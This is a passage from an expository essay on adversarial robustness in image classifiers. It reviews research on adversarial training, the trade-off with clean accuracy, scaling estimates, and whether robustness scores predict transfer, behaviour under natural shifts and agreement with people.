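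The basic procedure has changed little. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues, 2026) still uses ten-step adversarial training and TRADES as baselines. Its ResNet-18 trained with ten-step adversarial training scores 44.28 per cent under AutoAttack, almost exactly the same as the much wider network of 2017.

Gonçalves and colleagues add a small module that rescales the network's internal activations, which raises the score under the stronger test to 47.28 per cent. Under a 20-step PGD attack, the module raises accuracy from 49.12 to 58.66 per cent, but about two thirds of that gain disappears under the stronger test.

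### How far scale could go

Bartoldson and colleagues also tried to work out how much further the same approach could go. They trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 to 316 million parameters, on 5 to 100 million synthetic images. The images came from seven generator settings of different quality, and a network saw nearly every image only once. They then fitted formulas for the loss under attack. One of them has the form

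L(N, D) = A / Nᵃ + B / Dᵇ + E

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of images, and the other letters are constants estimated from the runs. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but E remains. Both B and E depend on how closely the synthetic images resemble real ones. The formula predicted the losses fairly well for two sets of images that had played no part in the fitting.

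It also showed that the previous record holder was too large for the amount of computation spent on it. A network less than a third of the size, trained on more images with the same amount of computation, scored 71.59 per cent, about one point higher.

With unlimited images of perfect quality, the formula predicts that accuracy under attack levels off near 90 per cent. Bartoldson and colleagues attribute this limit to attacked images that no longer show their original class. Reaching the human level, which they also put at about 90 per cent, would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time. Their best network took a little over 10²¹ operations.

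This estimate extrapolates by a factor of several hundred million. The curve is almost flat there, so a small error in the predicted ceiling or in the estimate of human accuracy changes the required computation enormously. The estimate also assumes that nobody finds a better training method. It is good evidence that scaling up the present method won't be enough, but the figure of 10³⁰ deserves little trust.

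Debenedetti and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a simpler formula, in which accuracy grows in proportion to computation raised to the power 0.01, so ten times the computation raises accuracy from 60 per cent to only 61.4. The formula can't hold indefinitely, since it would eventually predict accuracy above 100 per cent. It describes runs that differed in computation by a factor of about a hundred and used at most a million synthetic images.

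### The price in ordinary accuracy

Papers on robust networks normally report clean accuracy but rarely say how accurate the same network would have been with ordinary training. Bunzel collected these comparisons for 186 networks from RobustBench. The table gives the average difference in clean accuracy between the robust networks and ordinary ones of the same or a similar design. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

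| Dataset and radius | Robust networks | Mean clean accuracy | Difference, all matches | Difference, exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L2, 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | −3.50 | −4.04 |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity, 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | −7.59 | −7.92 |
| ImageNet, L-infinity, 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | −8.52 | −8.52 |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity, 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | −17.47 | −13.96 |

About half the matches are approximate, because in 94 of 184 cases Bunzel found no published accuracy for an ordinary network of the same design and used a related design instead. This matters most on CIFAR-100, where only ten matches are exact. The most robust CIFAR-10 network under L2 has a clean accuracy of 95.51 per cent, slightly above its reference, but the reference is a considerably smaller network, so the comparison may hide a loss of accuracy.

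Extra training data can also hide some of the accuracy lost by training against attacks. About a quarter of the robust networks on CIFAR-10 under L-infinity used additional images, which would raise an ordinary network's accuracy as well. Mądry and colleagues avoided both problems by training one design on the same data twice, once normally and once against attacks. The difference in accuracy was 7.9 points, close to Bunzel's average.

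The loss of clean accuracy is smaller for the best robust networks but has not disappeared. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 networks under L-infinity have an average clean accuracy of 93.65 per cent, while the best ordinary network of any design reaches 99.5 per cent. On ImageNet the corresponding figures are 77.94 and 91 per cent.

### A task where accuracy and robustness must conflict

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, argued that the loss of accuracy may be unavoidable. They built a task with two classes, y = 1 and y = −1. The first entry of each input equals y with probability p, for example 0.95, and −y otherwise. Each of the other d entries is η·y, for a very small η, plus normal noise with standard deviation 1.

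If d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, each weak entry alone is almost useless for predicting the class, but the average of these entries is 0.03·y with an error of only about 0.01. A classifier that uses the average is right 99.9 per cent of the time. An attacker who may change every entry by 0.06 can shift the average from 0.03·y to −0.03·y, which makes the classifier almost always wrong. The same change hardly affects the first entry, so a classifier that uses only that entry is right 95 per cent of the time, with or without the attack.

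Tsipras and colleagues prove that no classifier can have the best of both. If its clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ, and the radius is at least 2η, then

robust accuracy ≤ δ · p / (1 − p)

With p = 0.95, a classifier with 99 per cent clean accuracy can have at most 19 per cent robust accuracy. In 5 per cent of inputs, the first entry points to the wrong class. Since the classifier errs on only 1 per cent of all inputs, it must get at least four fifths of these right, which means following the weak entries against the first one. But an attacked input from the other 95 per cent looks exactly like one of these exceptions from the opposite class. The classifier therefore gets at most a fifth of those attacked inputs right, and a fifth of 95 per cent is 19 per cent.

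The theorem holds however much data the learner has, so in this task the low robust accuracy of an accurate classifier is not a fault in its training. But the result assumes that an attacked input keeps its original label. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) objects that the attack in this model does not produce proper adversarial examples under the paper's definition. In the numbers above, the weak entries of a typical attacked input favour the opposite class by about 66 million to one, while the first entry favours the original class by only 19 to one. The opposite class is therefore far more probable, so a classifier that changes its answer is making the better choice given the input.

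The toy example that Zhang and colleagues use to motivate TRADES has the same weakness. The inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, divided into bands as wide as the radius, and the true label alternates from one band to the next. A constant classifier has a robust accuracy of 50 per cent and the perfect classifier has zero, so the constant one scores better, as it did on the interval with a large radius.

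One could defend the original label in Tsipras and colleagues' task by saying that people rely on features like the first entry and would not change their answer, but this implies that people mislabel 5 per cent of ordinary inputs. Tsipras and colleagues accept something like this for real images, and suggest that networks may outperform people on some benchmarks by using brittle features that people ignore.

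### Classes that lie far apart

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* argues that real images don't resemble this task. In the model of Tsipras and colleagues, the classes overlap, and the attacker can move the centre of one class's weak entries onto the other's. In CIFAR-10, by contrast, every test image is at least 0.220 in L-infinity distance from the nearest training image of another class, which is about seven times the usual attack radius. In SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, the smallest distance between training images of different classes is about three times the radius after three faulty images are removed.

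Balls of the usual radius around images of different classes therefore don't overlap, so a classifier can be both accurate and robust on these images. The paper proves that such a classifier also exists for all the images the classes can contain, not only those in a dataset, if images of different classes are always at least two radii apart. The classifier in the proof assigns each input to the class that contains the closest image.

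This answers the claim that accuracy and robustness must conflict on data like CIFAR-10, at least if the images in the dataset are representative of images outside it. But building this classifier requires knowing every possible member of every class, so the theorem doesn't provide a way to train one. It also doesn't rule out a weaker claim by Tsipras and colleagues, that even where a perfect classifier exists, the networks people actually train may owe some of their accuracy to fragile features, which adversarial training removes. The experiments by Ilyas and colleagues, in which networks learned real classes from such features alone, make this quite plausible.

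### Too little data

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* instead attributes the problem to current training methods, which generalise badly. Under attack, its adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network was about 50 points less accurate on test images than on training images, much the same gap as Schmidt and colleagues had found. On unaltered images, the network's accuracy fell 16 points, from 99.84 per cent on the training set to 83.51 per cent on the test set, while an ordinary network's fell only six.

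If poor generalisation is the cause, methods that improve it should raise accuracy on both clean and attacked images. The paper tested dropout, which switches off random units during training. On SVHN, adding dropout to TRADES (β = 3) raised clean accuracy from 91.85 to 94.10 per cent and accuracy under attack from 54.37 to 62.41 per cent. On CIFAR-10, dropout also improved both measures for TRADES, but with plain adversarial training it raised clean accuracy and slightly lowered accuracy under attack.

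An alternative is to train on more data. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) combines TRADES with self-training, in which an ordinary network labels extra images and the robust network learns to reproduce those labels. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* tested a version of self-training without the extra images. Even with dropout, this version reached at most 85.49 per cent clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with almost 94 per cent for ordinary training.

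Results from Tsipras and colleagues suggest that scarce data doesn't fully explain why adversarial training lowers clean accuracy. They trained networks on subsets of different sizes and found that adversarial training improved clean accuracy when there were few images, especially on MNIST, probably because the perturbed copies served as extra data. As the subsets grew, the benefit shrank and then became a loss. If scarce data were the only cause, we would expect the loss to shrink with more data.

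However, their largest training sets were the standard ones, and results with synthetic images suggest that robust learning needs far more data. Between the network of Mądry and colleagues and that of Bartoldson and colleagues, robust accuracy rose by almost 30 points and clean accuracy rose from 87.3 to 93.68 per cent. Other things also changed, including the size of the network, but a fixed trade-off between the two measures would not have allowed both to rise. Limited data and poor generalisation probably explain a large part of the loss in accuracy, and fragile features may explain much of the rest.

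### Better on one measure, worse on another

If a network loses accuracy because it generalises poorly, the loss is a defect that better training could fix. The loss is harder to judge if it comes from giving up fragile features, because the network does worse on ordinary test images but may rely more on the features that people use. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether the goal of training was accuracy on those images or reliance on those features.

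In the TRADES results, raising β from 1 to 5 lowered clean accuracy by 5.29 points and raised accuracy under attack by 5.96 points. The network trained with β = 5 therefore gives more correct answers overall only when at least 47 per cent of inputs are attacked. Switching from ordinary training to the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues lowered clean accuracy by 7.9 points and raised accuracy under attack by about 46 points, so it gives more correct answers once about 15 per cent of inputs are attacked.

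A security team could estimate that share, but it doesn't exist for someone judging training, who uses attacked images only as a stand-in for other inputs that matter, such as photographs taken with a different camera or in bad weather. For that purpose, giving up clean accuracy is worthwhile only if resistance to attacks also improves accuracy on those inputs.

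## Testing what a robustness score predicts

Researchers can test whether resistance to attacks improves anything else by taking networks with known robustness scores and measuring something the score doesn't include. If the score reflects training quality, high-scoring networks should also do better against unfamiliar attacks, on photographs from other sources, and as starting points for new tasks, and they should agree more with people.

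### Attacks that training left out

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, trained 48 networks on 100 of the ImageNet classes, using eight kinds of attack at various strengths. Six of the attacks are new to a network trained only under L-infinity or L2. One uses the L1 norm, one warps the image, and one alters its JPEG-compressed form. The other three add fog, snow or a stripy texture called Gabor noise, with an algorithm choosing the most damaging version. A network's score for each attack is

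100 · (sum of its accuracies at six attack strengths) / (sum of the best accuracies at those strengths among networks trained against that attack)

A score of 100 means that the network does as well against an attack as networks trained against that attack. The last column of the table shows the average score across the six new attacks.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Score against L-infinity | Score against new attacks |
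|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| L-infinity, 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| L-infinity, 16/255 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| L-infinity, 32/255 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| L2, about 9.4 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |

The L-infinity score and the score against new attacks both rise up to a training radius of 4/255. Beyond 8/255, the score against new attacks falls while the L-infinity score is still rising. The network trained at 16/255 has a higher L-infinity score than the one trained at 4/255, but it does worse against the new attacks and is 9 points less accurate on ordinary photographs. The L-infinity score separates networks trained against attacks from undefended ones, but it is a poor guide to which defended network is better.

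Training on L-infinity and L2 attacks together took twice as much computation as training on L2 attacks alone, and it raised the score against new attacks only from 50.7 to 50.9. AugMix, which takes less computation and trains on random mixtures of ordinary image edits, raised that score from 13.2 to 23.2 for a network trained on all of ImageNet. The network's clean accuracy also rose slightly, but its L-infinity score was only 6.1. A network can therefore become noticeably more robust to new attacks while its L-infinity score hardly changes.

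Making a network more robust to one kind of change can also make it less robust to another. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) compares 32 attacks of five types and reports that training against warping transferred poorly to other types and sometimes made networks more vulnerable to them. Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018), in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, mention similar cases on MNIST, where networks trained by the method of Mądry and colleagues did worse than comparable undefended ones once the limits on the attacker were slightly loosened. They list weaknesses to changes such as adding the same constant to every pixel, rotating the digit by 20 degrees and flipping just five pixels.

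### Photographs from other sources

Attacks of any kind are still artificial. Someone judging training would rather know how a network does on new photographs, but comparing networks on those is harder than it looks, because a network that is more accurate on the original test set is usually more accurate on a new one too. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, therefore separate two quantities:

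effective robustness = accuracy on the new images − the accuracy expected of an ordinary network with the same accuracy on the original test set

relative robustness = accuracy on the new images − the accuracy of the same network without the special training

Suppose that one network's accuracy falls from 80 to 75 per cent on the new images, and another's falls from 90 to 76 per cent. The second is still slightly more accurate on those images, but the first loses much less accuracy. A useful training method should make a network lose less accuracy than expected, which is positive effective robustness, and also make it more accurate on the new images than ordinary training would. If only effective robustness is positive, the network would have done better on the new images with ordinary training.

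Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet networks on new test sets, including ImageNetV2, which Recht and colleagues had collected by repeating the procedure behind the original. Resistance to L2 and L-infinity attacks had almost no correlation (−0.05) with effective robustness on ImageNetV2. This is slightly weaker evidence against robustness scores than it appears, because ordinary networks' accuracy on the original test set predicted their accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly, leaving very little for any other measure to explain. But the conclusions were similar for the other natural test sets. Only training on larger and more varied data helped on several of them, and it did not improve every network.

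Video was a partial exception. Networks classified a frame and the frames just before and after it, and only the worst answer counted. These frames look almost the same to a person, so this is the natural test most like a norm ball. On two video datasets, adversarially trained networks were on average 6.7 and 4.9 points more accurate than their accuracy on the central frames would predict, so they were more consistent from frame to frame. However, their relative robustness was negative, meaning that ordinary training still gave more correct answers even when only the worst frame counted. For ResNet-50 networks, relative robustness averaged −8.5 points on one dataset and −0.7 on the other.

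The best result came from ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, sculptures and other renderings of ImageNet objects. One network trained on PGD examples was 22.7 points more accurate there than expected and 5.7 points more accurate than its ordinary counterpart. A sculpture of a dog keeps the dog's shape but not its fur, and a network that has learned to ignore faint patterns may classify it more accurately. This explanation is a guess, but it would also explain why there was no benefit on ImageNetV2, whose images are photographs much like those in ImageNet.

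On CIFAR-10, Croce and colleagues found that networks with higher robust accuracy were also more accurate on corrupted images, on the newly collected CIFAR-10.1 and on CINIC-10, which takes its images from another source. However, they did not adjust for clean accuracy. Their networks with higher robust accuracy often had higher clean accuracy too, which could explain much of the correlation, so the apparent contradiction with the ImageNet result may not be real.

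Averages over many kinds of corruption can also hide large losses on some of them. In one experiment, adversarial training reduced accuracy on images with simulated fog from 85.7 to 55.3 per cent, and it also reduced accuracy under changes of contrast. Fog is a coarse change that washes out large areas, whereas most perturbations that fool an ordinary network are fine patterns. Adversarial training makes networks more resistant to fine and medium-scale patterns but less resistant to coarse ones. Consistent with this, Kang and colleagues found that L2 training improved their networks considerably against every new attack except fog. Drivers encounter fog far more often than gradient attacks, so this would be a bad tradeoff for a camera in a car.

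### Learning a new task

The most encouraging results come from transfer learning, in which a network trained on one dataset is the starting point for learning another. In *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) compared ordinary and adversarially trained ImageNet networks on 12 new classification tasks. In the simpler version, they kept the network fixed and trained only a linear classifier on the outputs of its last hidden layer. In the other, they retrained the whole network on the new task.

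| New task | Fixed network, ordinary | Fixed network, robust | Retrained, ordinary | Retrained, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 81.29% | 95.50% | 97.72% | 98.70% |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.08% | 81.16% | 86.20% | 89.22% |
| Aircraft models | 38.52% | 44.24% | 86.19% | 86.26% |
| Flowers | 91.83% | 92.05% | 97.13% | 96.94% |

With the networks held fixed, the robust ones did better on all 12 tasks, although on some the difference was tiny. With retraining, they did better on nine, tied on one and were very slightly behind on two. The best robust networks also beat the ordinary one as starting points for finding and outlining objects.

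The robust networks did better after retraining even though they were less accurate on ImageNet itself. One robust network had only 41.03 per cent accuracy on ImageNet but reached 95.99 per cent on CIFAR-10 after retraining, while an ordinary network of the same design had 60.97 per cent on ImageNet and reached 95.55 per cent on CIFAR-10. The robust network's hidden layers must have contained something useful that its ImageNet accuracy did not reflect. Salman and colleagues think that robustness and ImageNet accuracy each help transfer. Among six network designs all trained at an L2 radius of 3, ImageNet accuracy was even more strongly correlated with CIFAR-10 accuracy than it was among ordinary networks.

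Higher robustness did not always mean better transfer, however. When the researchers chose the training radius separately for each task, the best value was 3 for CIFAR-10 and 1 for CIFAR-100, but about a tenth as large for most of the others. They suggest that a large radius hurts tasks that depend on fine detail, because a network trained to ignore perturbations of length 3 will also ignore any real difference shorter than that, perhaps including the one between two models of aircraft. CIFAR images have to be enlarged sevenfold in each direction to fit an ImageNet network, which makes the differences between them longer. When the researchers shrank the images of all 12 tasks to CIFAR-10's size and then enlarged them again, the curves relating training radius to accuracy became much more alike.

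These results support the idea that some adversarial training gives a network more useful features. The best amount of training depends on the task the network is used for next, so the results give no reason to prefer a network with 60 per cent robust accuracy to one with 50 per cent.

### Gradients that people can read

The gradient with respect to the image usually looks like noise for an ordinary network, but Tsipras and colleagues saw edges and other recognisable parts of the object in the gradient for an adversarially trained one. Salman and colleagues describe two related findings. Changing an image to strongly activate one unit of a robust network tends to produce a recognisable pattern, without the extra constraints that ordinary networks need. One can also roughly reconstruct a photograph by searching for an image that produces the same activity in a robust network's last hidden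 layer, but this method fails for ordinary networks.

A much simpler classifier shows why it would be premature to conclude that the robust network recognises images as people do. Galloway and colleagues returned to the panda paper's logistic regression, which distinguished 3s from 7s. They set its weights to the difference between the average 3 and the average 7, then trained it a little further with a penalty on large weights. The gradient of a linear classifier is its weights, so an attack on this one visibly draws a faint 3 over a 7, or the reverse. At the same radius, its error under attack was 59 per cent, compared with 99 per cent in the panda paper, but its error on ordinary digits rose from 1.6 to 4 per cent.

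Both the gradient and the robustness score improved, but the classifier still only compares each digit with two blurry averages, and it classifies ordinary handwriting less accurately than before. Readable gradients are evidence that a network responds to patterns people can also see, but not that it combines those patterns sensibly.

### Detecting an overused test set

Adversarial examples can also help check test error, the most common measure of training. Researchers have used the same few test sets for years and mostly publish whatever scores well on them, so networks may have overfitted to those images. *Detecting Overfitting via Adversarial Examples* (Werpachowski, György and Szepesvári, 2019) presents a way to check for this without collecting new photographs.

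1. Leave every test image that the network gets wrong as it is.
2. Shift every other image by up to five pixels in each direction, and keep the shifted copy that the network gets most badly wrong. If it gets every copy right, keep the original.
3. For each resulting image x′ that the network gets wrong, count the correctly classified images that the attack would move onto x′. Call this number n(x′).
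4. Give that error a weight of 1/(1 + n(x′)), add up the weights and divide by the number of test images.

The weights undo the effect of the attack. Suppose the network mislabels an image and the attack would move three correctly classified neighbours onto it. If a photograph shifted by a few pixels is as likely as the original, the attack makes the mislabelled image four times as common, so it gets a weight of 1/4. The weighted error therefore has the same expected value as the ordinary test error if the network is independent of the test set. A network fitted to the test images gets them right unusually often compared with their neighbours. The attack then finds too many errors near those images, and the weighted error is higher than the test error.

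As a check, Werpachowski and colleagues applied the method to an ImageNet network and its own 1.27 million training images, and it detected overfitting with more than 99.999 per cent confidence. It detected none on the 50,000 test images, with a p-value of 0.96 for that network and 1 for a set of 120 networks of another design. This result is only mildly reassuring, because the method also detected no overfitting on samples of the training set that were the same size as the test set.

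An early version of the paper also covered CIFAR-10, with the images slightly enlarged to leave room for shifts. Results for single networks were inconclusive, but averaging over 1,250 training runs of one design gave a p-value of 0.028, which the researchers took as strong evidence that the design was fitted to the test set. In the final version, they omit this experiment and say that the method does not suit MNIST or CIFAR-10. Images in these datasets are centred, so a shifted copy is less likely than the original and the weights would be wrong. The CIFAR-10 result is therefore weak evidence of fitting to the test set.

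Counting adversarial examples could not replace this calculation, because a network can have an adversarial shift for many of its test images without having overfitted to them. Such errors may be just as common around unseen photographs. Only the comparison with the ordinary test error can show whether the network has overfitted.

### Images that divide robust networks

If training against attacks teaches a network the categories that people use, robust networks should also agree with people about unusual images. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues tested this with four ImageNet networks of different designs, all trained against attacks within an L-infinity radius of 4/255. The networks' accuracies under AutoAttack ranged from 42.2 to 62.3 per cent.

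The researchers looked for images on which two of these networks confidently disagree. They used an image generator trained on ImageNet and adjusted its inputs to minimise

−log P₁(A) − log P₂(B)

where P₁(A) is the probability that one network gives to class A, such as "lion", and P₂(B) is the probability that the other gives to class B, such as "race car". The search did not use gradients, so gradient masking could not affect it. With six pairs of networks, 56 ordered pairs of classes and three images for each combination, they had 1,008 images. All of them contained something like an object, though some were hard to describe.

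Sixty people each judged 168 images without a time limit. They chose between the two classes the networks had given and said whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing. Each image received ten judgments.

| Predictor of a person's choice | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Each of the four networks, on images made to set it against another | 48.6 to 51.3% |
| Majority of the other nine people, on the same images | 85.0 to 86.8% |
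| Each of the four networks, on images made with the other three | 64.6 to 72.0% |
| 17 other robust networks, on all images | 60.7 to 73.2%, average 67.3% |
| One other person, on all images | 81.3% |

The networks also disagreed with people about pictures that people found clear. When all ten people gave the same answer, the four networks matched it only 45.3 to 54.5 per cent of the time on images made to divide them. When people said they were certain, the figures were 48.0 to 52.6 per cent. A measure that also takes confidence into account showed a weak positive match for the two convolutional networks and no clear match for the two transformers.

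The test's design fixed the average score of the four networks at 50 per cent, however good or bad they were. The two networks in a pair always gave different answers, and people had to choose one of those two, so every choice agreed with exactly one network. An individual network could still have scored well above the others. In a simulation where people's choices followed one network's preferences, that network scored about 86 per cent, which means the other three must have averaged about 38. With people, all four scored near 50 per cent, so none was closer to people than the rest. Four networks that agreed with people on 99 per cent of ordinary photographs could have produced the same result, because the search looks for images on which the networks disagree.

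The 17 other networks were not used in the search, so the experiment did not fix their average in advance. They agreed with individual people 14 points less often than people agreed with one another. But they resemble the four networks in training and design, so pictures that divide those four are likely to be hard for the other 17 too, whereas nobody selected the pictures to divide people. The 14-point gap is therefore probably larger than it would be on randomly chosen images, and it doesn't measure how often robust networks and people disagree in general.

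Agreement with people did not rise with robust accuracy. The 17 networks had AutoAttack accuracies from 38.8 to 61.4 per cent. Reznik and colleagues calculated six rank correlations between the networks' agreement with people and their size, clean accuracy or accuracy under PGD. The correlations ranged from −0.31 to 0.15, and none was significant. With so few networks, a correlation had to be about 0.5 or more to be significant, so a modest link is still possible. The networks also differed in many other ways, including their training data.

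The study included no ordinarily trained networks, so it can't show whether adversarial training brought these networks closer to people. Earlier work that the paper cites suggests that it does, because people tended to side with an adversarially trained network when it disagreed with an ordinary one about synthetic images based on MNIST or CIFAR-10. The two results are consistent if training against attacks removes some errors that no person would make but gives the network little information about where one category should end and the next begin. The training constrains the network's answers only near the training photographs, and these synthetic images need not be close to any of them.

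### What to report beside robust accuracy

Clean accuracy should come first, along with the clean accuracy of the same design trained normally on the same data. Without the normally trained network, there is no way to calculate relative robustness, and a network that loses less accuracy on new photographs can look better than one that classifies more of them correctly.

A test of robust accuracy should cover a range of radii and at least a few kinds of attack that training did not use. Galloway and colleagues point out that "one score does not tell the full story" even for a linear classifier, where the attack is exact. With an extremely large weight penalty, they could reduce their logistic regression's error under attack to 25 per cent, but they doubted that this made it a robust classifier. The new attacks should also vary in strength, because Kang and colleagues had a network that seemed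 to resist small warps but failed badly on larger ones.

Natural test sets are the closest available substitute for the inputs that matter, so their results deserve at least as much space as the attack results. Listing the results for each test set separately is better than averaging them, because a gain on paintings and a loss in fog could cancel out, even though most users care much more about one than the other.

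A network's confidence also matters, because users may rely on it to decide when a person should check the answer. If a network gives its answers a probability of 70 per cent, about 70 per cent of them should be right. Croce and colleagues measured the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy on CIFAR-10. It was 4 per cent for an ordinary network but averaged 21 per cent for networks trained under L-infinity, most of which gave confidence scores that were far too low. Rescaling the scores after training removed much of the gap, but not all. These networks were also worse at giving low confidence to pictures from other datasets, such as house numbers and textures. Networks trained under L2 had neither problem to the same degree, so both problems seem to depend on the kind of adversarial training.

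Accuracy for each class is easy to report as well. Among the L-infinity networks, "deer" lost far more accuracy under attack than its clean accuracy would suggest, which a single average doesn't show. Overall, though, the gaps between classes were smaller in more robust networks.

To test whether a network has learned the categories people use, researchers have to compare its answers with people's. The pictures should include a random sample, to estimate how common disagreement is, and some chosen to provoke disagreement, to show what it looks like. The report should also say how often people agree with one another and how an ordinary network does on the same pictures, because a figure like 67 per cent is hard to interpret without that information.
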